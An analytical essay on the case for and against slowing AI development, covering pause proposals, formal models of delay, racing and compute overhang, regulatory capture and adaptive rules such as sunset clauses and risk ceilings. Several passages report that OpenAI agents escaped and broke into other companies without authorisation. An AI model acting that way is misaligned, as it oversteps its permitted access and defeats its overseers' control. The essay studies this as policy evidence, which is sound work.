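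The journalist VandeHei (2026) made more specific claims about timing in *Behind the Curtain*. He wrote in September that, according to almost every expert he had talked to in private, the chances of the worst outcomes would probably explode "early next year". He added that the United States might never have more leverage over China than it has now, because China could catch up. He gave no mechanism for the first claim beyond fast progress, and his sources for it are anonymous, so readers can't check it.

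*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to pass a law before the November elections was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, who was trying to pass a bill requiring companies to have an AI "kill switch", thought a broader bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the session after them too. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI. He compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If legislators can't act faster, slowing AI development is one way to give them time to regulate it.

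The table gives the main reason for acting now in each proposal.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Main reason for acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Six months without training stronger models | Time for safety work |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | Irreversible harm |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | A closing window for preparing them |
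| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Outside evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Time for safety research |
| Miotti, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | A closing window for governments |
| Lifland, December 2026 | A pause now, then an international deal | Many years for safety research |

Most of the proposals draw on more than one reason. Amodei's call to buy time, for instance, is urgent only because he expects self-improving AI to soon make slowing down much harder.

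### Was the 2023 letter premature?

In the 2 June 2026 version of *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo write that, in retrospect, the 2023 letter "seems premature". More powerful systems had not caused significant harm in the three years since, and building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. They don't oppose slowing down in general, and they show that their cap on the rate of progress still works if delay also gives people time to make the technology safer.

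Amodei, who now wants to slow down, agrees that doing so in 2023 would have been less useful. In his September essay, he says the question was always what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

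The signatories can reasonably reply that a good outcome does not prove that the risk was worth taking. Suppose somebody in 2023 thought there was a 10 percent chance that stronger models would cause a catastrophe within three years. Three years without a catastrophe are almost as likely on this view as on the view that there was no danger, so they do little to show which was right. The signatories could add that agreement might have been easier in 2023, when companies had less money at stake and fewer of them could train such models.

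Seven weeks after the date on Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out. The incident did little damage, so it does not contradict the paper's statement about harm up to June. But it makes the record of little harm less reassuring, because the agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

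But the incident is poor evidence that the six-month pause proposed in March 2023 would have helped. The pause would have ended that September, and unless people had used it to build lasting institutions or make real progress on safety, the same breach would probably have happened about half a year later. The reply therefore supports the signatories' caution more than it supports the pause.

### What is a year's delay worth?

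Both the cost and the benefit of delay can go into one calculation. Suppose that advanced AI will turn out well with probability p, that failure is worth nothing, and that each year of delay costs a fraction c of the value of the future. Going ahead now is worth p. Waiting a year is worth (1 − c)(p + d), where d is the increase in the chance of success. Waiting is better if

d > pc/(1 − c)

If success is 80 percent likely and a year's delay reduces its value by 1 percent, d must be greater than 0.8 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.8 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent, but not if it raised it only to 80.5 percent. The required gain is smaller when success is less likely, about half a point at a 50 percent chance, because delay loses nothing in the cases where AI would have failed anyway.

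The same formula applies to the proposed waiting period. If a wait of 60 to 90 days postponed advanced AI by four months, the loss would be a third of one percent, and the wait would have to raise the chance of success by a little over a quarter of a percentage point to justify the delay. That seems easy to achieve, but the wait would not achieve it if companies spent the extra months preparing to go faster afterwards.

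How long a delay is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction depends on whose future counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached an extreme answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation could last for billions of years, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of it. He concluded that, on a utilitarian view that counts everyone who might ever live, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

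The formula also leaves out the value of learning, which is the subject of the dispute about quasi-option value. Defenders of delay argue that changes caused by AI will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about it, so a small improvement in the odds of a very good future matters more than reaching that future ten years sooner. If the chance of success is 80 percent, raising it by 2 points justifies a ten-year delay only if each year of delay reduces the value of success by less than about a quarter of one percent. People who care mainly about distant generations will easily accept a rate that low, but the delay is not justified at the 1 percent figure.

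As with Arrow and Fisher's forest, learning can make delay worthwhile even if it does not make AI any safer. Suppose a future without advanced AI is worth a tenth as much as success, and a year of study will show for certain whether the system is safe. Going ahead now is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.81, because people can forgo advanced AI if the system turns out to be unsafe.

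One objection is that this reasoning would recommend delaying any large change, including the industrial revolution. One reply is that caution could have been right at the time even though industrialisation went well overall. A better reply is that people in the eighteenth century had little prospect of learning what they needed to know by waiting. Ten years of thought could not have shown them what two centuries of burning coal would do. AI researchers can at least study existing models, so the objection is weaker in their case.

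### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), instead considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

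His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives a longer life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so a risk of up to 97 percent is acceptable. This startling figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

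Never launching is seldom the real alternative, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the earlier case, with an 80 percent chance of success, launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of expected life. Someone who waits a year gains about one more ordinary year but has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. If that year of research raises the chance of success by d, waiting gives 1 + 0.975 × 1,400 × (0.8 + d) years, which is better than launching now only if d is more than about 2 percentage points.

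The next table compares different views of the loss from a year's delay. The last column assumes that the risk starts at 20 percent and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so the first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points.

| Whose future counts | Gain needed to justify the first year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year | 2.0 points | 8 months |
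| A year's delay costs 1% of the future | 0.8 points | 8 years |
| All generations, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.08 points | 29 years |
| All generations, for a billion years, with no other risk | Under a millionth of a point | 160 years |

The same facts about AI therefore support either a delay of eight months or one of more than a century. Even people who care about the distant future might not want to wait for ever, because each year without superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics, that it might help prevent (third row).

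Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A life expectancy of 40 years implies a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 only if people are equally likely to die in every year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of his figure, because most people alive today are not yet old. At that rate, a one-year delay would need to gain only about half a percentage point. The deaths it causes would be mainly among the old and the sick, who, Bostrom points out, have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

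In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 20 percent, if research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once because waiting achieves so little. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about two and a half years, and if it removes nine-tenths, the best delay is fifteen months. Disagreement about the speed of research can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger.

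Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom's claim is narrower. In a note introducing an online version, he says he had also planned to analyse which timing best protects humanity's long-term future, and that anyone who wants the best timing overall would have to consider this too. Governments usually give far more weight to living people than to remote generations. But many living people care about their grandchildren and about whether humanity survives them, so a government that served only its present citizens might still choose to wait longer than eight months.

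### Now, or at the last moment?

Bostrom's later models suggest that the timing of a pause matters more than its total length. He divides development into the period before AI systems capable of superintelligence exist and the period between building them and using them widely. Safety researchers have to work on weaker substitutes in the first period but can study the real system in the second, so he expects safety research to advance rapidly at the start of the second period and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the second period fairly quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

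The case for limiting development now therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from today's models. If Amodei is right that they can learn a great deal, they can already make some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects later, and slowing down now would give them time to do so. But an early pause would waste time that would be more valuable later if today's models differ from the final ones as much as GPT-4 differed from today's.

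A pause at the last moment also requires someone to recognise that a system has reached the critical level before it escapes or a rival releases one like it, and to be able to make every leading developer stop. Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker who can do this at will. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacks the tools to do it. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's timing therefore has a reason to start building those tools years before the pause.

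## What is the case against limiting AI development now?

Someone can accept that AI may do great harm and still think limiting its development now would be a mistake. Officials might set the limit in the wrong place, and rivals might ignore it. Many opponents also doubt that the danger will arrive soon enough to require a limit now.

### Nobody knows where to set the limit

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared, or too late to prevent the harm. Opponents of a limit emphasise the risk of ineffective or unnecessary measures.

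In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are a poor basis for limiting AI development. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. For an AI catastrophe there are no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

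This ignorance also weakens the case for doing nothing, since they accept that the consequences of inaction are just as uncertain. Their argument about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, may also support limits. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the matter. But Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of an answer makes it worthwhile to postpone an irreversible step. If researchers can find the answer without building stronger models, a speculative risk is a reason to delay those models until they do.

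In the debate over evidence-based policy, Casper and colleagues want faster regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but both sides support rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report failures. They disagree mainly about what to do if the evidence is still poor when a dangerous model seems close.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, would rely on product liability instead of official approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts assess harm after it happens, so officials wouldn't have to predict it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability often works better than advance restrictions, though his main model caps harm at twice the value of one improvement in the technology.

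Liability is much weaker against catastrophes, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of doing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

### AI may spread slowly enough for people to adapt

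Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI will change society over decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and people have to reorganise their work to use them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

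Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's harms, like its benefits, come from deployment, so people can correct mistakes as they deploy it.

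Some opponents of limits recommend resilience instead, which means preparing so that accidents and attacks do less damage. Email filters can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These defences don't all fail if one powerful model leaks. Restricting AI to a few companies would make many products depend on the same models and share their flaws.

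The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected fast progress in the laboratory and slow effects outside it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI capabilities have grown far faster. The evaluation group METR reported in the same month that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

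Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone can forecast, so a tie is compatible with their view, but a clear lead for the bots in later rounds would count against it.

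The argument from slow adoption is weakest for deliberate attacks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concluded that AI is not a normal technology. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but argue that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and have come to be used mainly for defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

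OpenAI's July breach is harder to reconcile with their account. They argued that organisations give a system access to important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, but nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to the companies they broke into. The damage was small, which is some evidence that ordinary defences can limit the harm, but the breach happened before any customer had adopted the system.

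Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. The evidence for such a discontinuity is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). But OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

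Resilience and limits are often compatible. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". The clearest conflict is over open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to promote cautiously, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Resilience also has to be built and paid for, and a government that rejects limits in favour of resilience but doesn't fund it ends up with neither. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the American government has done little about resilience.

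### A limit could hand the lead to a rival

Amodei warns that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has also said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay). If a country is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival continues at full speed, it loses its lead in a year. The lead would last longer if the rival progresses partly by copying, because the leader's slowdown would leave it less to copy.

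This objection is in tension with the previous one. If AI takes decades to spread, a few months' lead in the laboratory matters less than how well a country uses the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this has a major effect on their power.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end all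 profits for both. In the paper's main examples, this risk grows as the leading technology advances.

A firm has reason to continue while each further step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the added chance of disaster. In one example, two evenly matched firms that can see each other's decisions stop no later than

t = ln[(b + s/2)/h] / k

Here b is the rate at which better technology enlarges the prize, s is how strongly a technological lead attracts customers, h is the initial yearly risk of disaster, and k is the rate at which that risk grows. The table uses the paper's illustrative values of 0.3 for b, 0.2 for h and 0.4 for k, and takes one unit of time to be a year.

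| Situation | When development stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| A lead attracts no extra customers (s = 0) | 1.0 years | 22% |
| A lead attracts customers (s = 1), but the rival never started | 1.9 years | 44% |
| A lead attracts customers (s = 1), and the firms are level | Up to 3.5 years | Up to 78% |

Rivalry can therefore lead the firms to accept much more risk, but it doesn't make them race forever. Once the risk is high enough, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

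That reasoning depends on the firms noticing each other's decisions and trusting each other to be rational. In another example, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. If both firms are known to be rational, they can both choose never to stop only if each would take more than 15 years on average to detect that the other had stopped. But if each firm fears that the other may be irrational and never stop, the delay in detection matters much more.

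| Average delay in detecting a stop | Racing is certain if the chance that the rival is rational is below | Racing for ever becomes increasingly unlikely above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |

Between the two thresholds, the firms might both stop at once or both race. If detection takes two years and each firm has an even chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms would race forever is at most about 4 percent. Faster detection doesn't always help. Cutting the delay from four years to 15 months raises the first threshold, because each firm is more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

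These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme and both firms know it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China. A government that merely thinks the danger is small could then behave like the irrational firm, so shared evidence about the risk may matter as much as inspections.

The results also depend on the risk ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing systems remain dangerous, a higher constant risk makes firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is permanent. If firms could resume, the threat of resuming might enforce an earlier stop, but it could also sustain a longer race.

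The model supports the objection if rivals can't observe a limit, or if they doubt the danger when the limit is adopted. The objection is much weaker against a limit that depends on others joining. Lifland's plan to pause, seek a deal and resume slowly if China refuses is an attempt at such a limit, though the pause would use up some of America's lead.

### A pause could end in a sudden jump

If a rule stops companies from training larger models but lets them keep buying chips, they build up spare computing power. When the rule ends, they can move up several steps in model size at once. Sam Altman made a version of this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought that reaching powerful AI sooner would probably make later progress more gradual, because less spare computing power, which he called a compute overhang, would have built up.

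Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year. After a two-year halt, a company could train a model with sixteen times as much computation as the last one. Researchers would miss the chance to study the models in between, which is a loss if they learn from each generation how to make the next one safer.

A sixteenfold jump is probably an overestimate, because companies have less reason to buy chips they can't use for training. If they kept the same budget for the largest run and a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, the jump would be only about 1.7-fold. Better algorithms would increase the jump unless the rule also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

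The sixteenfold jump would only bring the company to where it would have been without a pause. The government could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If it allowed eightfold growth a year from the old limit, developers would return to their original path after four years. However, the government would have to keep enforcing the limit while companies owned enough chips to exceed it. The objection is weak against Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days, because at fourfold growth a year, the available computation would rise by only 26 to 41 percent in that time.

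### Limits could protect large companies or expand the state

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In September, Sacks had suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

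Regulation can favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. If safety evaluations cost $50 million a year, they take 0.5% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, but 50% at one that brings in $100 million. Exempting smaller models removes this burden only until a small company tries to compete at the frontier. A cap on capability, by contrast, constrains the leaders first and lets others catch up, though the leaders might still welcome it if it spared them an expensive race.

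A company's commercial motive for supporting regulation doesn't show that the danger is invented. DuPont had patented a way to make a CFC substitute before the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still prevented enormous damage. But a commercial motive is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

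Sacks says safety is up to the developers and the alarm "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He has told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Self-driving cars offer some support for trusting companies, since Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the more careful ones did better. Waymo became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulation was partly responsible for the careful companies' success.

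Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about state power. They argue that a serious attempt to keep dangerous AI out of circulation would require governments to control which models companies release, and perhaps which research they publish. They see an early sign of such control in the American government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, because each more capable model could prompt demands for further powers.

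That demand is fair, and limiting only the largest training runs would meet part of it, because officials would have to monitor only a few developers. Leaving those developers alone could also concentrate power in whichever company won the race.

### A limit could be hard to lift

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, so irreversibility is a reason to hesitate before restricting a technology as well as before releasing one. In the earlier two-period example, waiting for a study was worth 8 because the government would adopt the technology as soon as the study showed it was harmless. Suppose instead that there is a chance s that the government keeps the limit even after that result, perhaps because officials or protected companies depend on it. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − s), while irreversible adoption is still worth 4, so adopting now is better if s is above one half.

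When the government might be able to withdraw a harmful technology, the comparison depends on both kinds of irreversibility. With q as the chance that withdrawal fails, adopting now is worth 10 − 6q, so waiting is better only if

q > 1/3 + 4s/3

| Chance that the limit outlasts its purpose | How likely withdrawal must be to fail before waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 67% |
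| 50% | 100% |

So even a modest risk that a limit will persist considerably weakens the case for it, at least for moderate harms. The result is different for extinction. In the earlier example of a technology that might destroy everything on first use, waiting for a study was better if the loss exceeded 40. If the limit might persist, that threshold rises to 40 + 40s, which is only 80 even if the limit were certain to persist.

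Governments vary in how quickly they repeal or relax their rules. The American government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They contrast encryption with dynamite, which terrorists used in attacks that contributed to a lasting expansion of government surveillance. The rules on recombinant DNA loosened within a few years, but Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once in thirty years.

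These are selected examples, so they can't establish a typical rate. A broader study, *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected whether they survived. It covered spending programmes, which may be easier to end than regulations because Congress regularly has to fund them.

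American AI rules have so far been easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with a Biden-era rule on exporting AI chips, his administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Both were executive measures, which a new president can undo without Congress. A president might cancel such a limit before it achieves its purpose, but an act of Congress would be harder to remove if it proved mistaken.

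## Can early rules be written so that they can be corrected?

Collingridge expected people to keep making mistakes about new technologies, so he advised them to prefer choices they could correct. He did not think better forecasts would solve his dilemma.

### Collingridge's remedy

*The Social Control of Technology* describes a decision as easy to correct if people would soon discover that it was wrong, if the mistake would do little harm in the meantime, and if they could change course quickly and cheaply. Suppose a country expects to need more electricity. It can build one large power station over ten years, or ten small ones at a rate of one a year. If demand hasn't grown after three years, the first plan leaves it with an unfinished station it doesn't need, while the second leaves it with three working stations and lets it stop spending. The small stations may be the better choice even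 if their electricity costs somewhat more.

An early rule is easier to correct if people can tell when it is wrong. Parliament could have corrected a bad speed limit in 1908 by changing a number. A cap on engine power would have been harder to correct, mainly because nobody would have noticed the mistake. People would have counted accidents without seeing the ambulances and buses that the cap had kept from being built. A limit on development therefore needs to leave some way of finding out what it prevents, such as the sealed laboratories where biologists went on splicing genes.

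### Sunset clauses, reviews and triggers

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, had a ten-year clause and expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A review date only obliges somebody to reconsider the rule. If legislators then fail to act because they are busy or deadlocked, as they often are, the rule stays in force, whereas a sunset clause would end it.

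The two-period example shows when each is better. A limit that might persist after a study had shown the technology to be harmless made waiting worth 8(1 − s), where s is the chance of that happening. A sunset clause can bring s close to zero, but the limit may then lapse even though the study has found harm. If the chance of that is e, waiting is worth

8(1 − s) − 6e

A sunset clause that removes a 25 percent chance of the limit outliving its purpose is worth having if it adds less than a 33 percent chance of the limit lapsing when it is needed. If the harm were 400 instead of 30, the added chance would have to be below 2.5 percent. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules against moderate harms. For a possible catastrophe, it is safer to keep the limit until evidence justifies lifting it, and to set a review date so that somebody looks at the evidence.

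Legislators can also tie a limit to a test result, so that the limit begins when a model shows a dangerous ability or ends when developers meet a safety standard. Such a rule has to specify what happens when the test is inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making biological or chemical weapons. A rule that required proof of danger would not have triggered the stricter safeguards.

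An adaptive rule goes further because it is designed from the start to become stricter or looser as evidence arrives. The Montreal Protocol came close to this with its regular reviews, but the first recombinant DNA guidelines had no good way to change.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, in which Koh and Sanguanmoo called the 2023 letter premature, examines what rule a regulator should choose when a firm may know more than the regulator does. The paper assumes that the technology's level, which can represent how capable it is or how widely people use it, can rise but not fall. The firm is keener to raise it than society is, because the firm bears only part of the harm or keeps more than its share of the gains.

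The regulator caps how much the level may rise in each period. It bases the cap on the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may go more slowly without penalty. The regulator revises the cap as people learn from use or from the passage of time.

An example shows why this works well even in the worst case. Suppose society would gain 10 from the next step if it is harmless and lose 30 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 20 percent, so the step is worth 2 on average and the regulator allows it. The firm would gain 10 if the step is harmless and lose only 10 if it is harmful, so it goes ahead unless it thinks harm is more likely than not.

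If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it takes the step and society gets 2 on average. If the firm has instead run private tests, there is a one in five chance that they raise its estimate of the probability of harm to 60 percent; otherwise they lower it to 10 percent. The firm stops if the estimate rises, which brings society's average up to 4.8. If the tests could never raise the estimate above 40 percent, the firm would always go ahead, even when stopping would be better for society. The average would still be 2, because reassuring results would offset the worrying ones.

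On average, society is therefore at least as well off as if the regulator had been in control, and the firm's private knowledge may make it better off. No rule can guarantee that society will be better off, because the firm may have no private knowledge.

A tax gives weaker protection than a hard limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that becomes slightly more optimistic after each step without a disaster and is always just confident enough to continue, although society would have stopped on the same evidence. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large under a simple tax on development, but a hard limit bounds it, and the regulator can move that limit as it learns.

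The regulator also has a reason to keep the moving cap, because at every stage it would choose that rule again on the evidence it then has. Some other rules give the same guarantee at the start, such as one that also pays the firm for getting close to the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payment, because without it the firm would be more willing to stop when it learned something worrying. *Technology Speed Limits* proves that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the moving cap is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

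This result assumes a regulator that cares only about society's interests and can measure and enforce the cap. A real regulator also faces lobbying, elections and foreign rivals, any of which could make it abandon a good rule. The paper also does not calculate how fast AI should advance. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a crude speed limit of this kind, and it would become adaptive if the law specified which findings would lengthen or shorten the wait.

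### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A regulator that slows AI down may have to reassure both people who fear a catastrophe and people who fear falling behind a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether the regulator can make a firm promise to both groups. The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The second is a deadline for each stage of development, which may arrive no more than a fixed number of months late.

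Both promises depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A short delay makes AI much safer if the research is productive, but otherwise keeping the risk below the ceiling could take years and miss the deadline.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, the estimated time a rival would need to catch up.

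Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. The shortest time in which researchers could bring it below the ceiling is

ln(h/c) / r

where h is the final model's hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, without protection, c is the ceiling and r is the fastest rate at which research can reduce the logarithm of the hazard. With h at 2.82, c at 0.0492 and r at 0.236, the answer is about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing but safety research is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.

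Gan proposes a policy that can keep them if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development that would have used half of the total needs only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research.

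| Lowest productivity the government cannot rule out, relative to Gan's assumption | Can it promise both? | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of AI services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with a shorter first phase | 8% | 4.1% |

The policy in the third row therefore cuts the risk from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, but gives up 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. It would be harder to carry out than a 13 percent loss makes it sound, because customers would get no service at all for two and a half years. It is hard to imagine a government or a company holding to that.

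As Gan says, these figures follow from a set of assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent risk is one group's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The assumed productivity of research comes from the same group's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent, which Gan translates into a year's pause. The policy also relies on what people learn from early models to protect them from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for the policy to work at all.

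The scenario is more useful for comparing kinds of rule. A ceiling on risk adapts to what safety researchers achieve, because development slows down if they make little progress. A ceiling that delays development by the full 12 months at Gan's assumed productivity would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under a rule that fixes the shares of computing power for customers, safety and development, the timetable stays the same whatever researchers achieve, so the risk varies instead. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend more months running dangerous models without learning how to control them.

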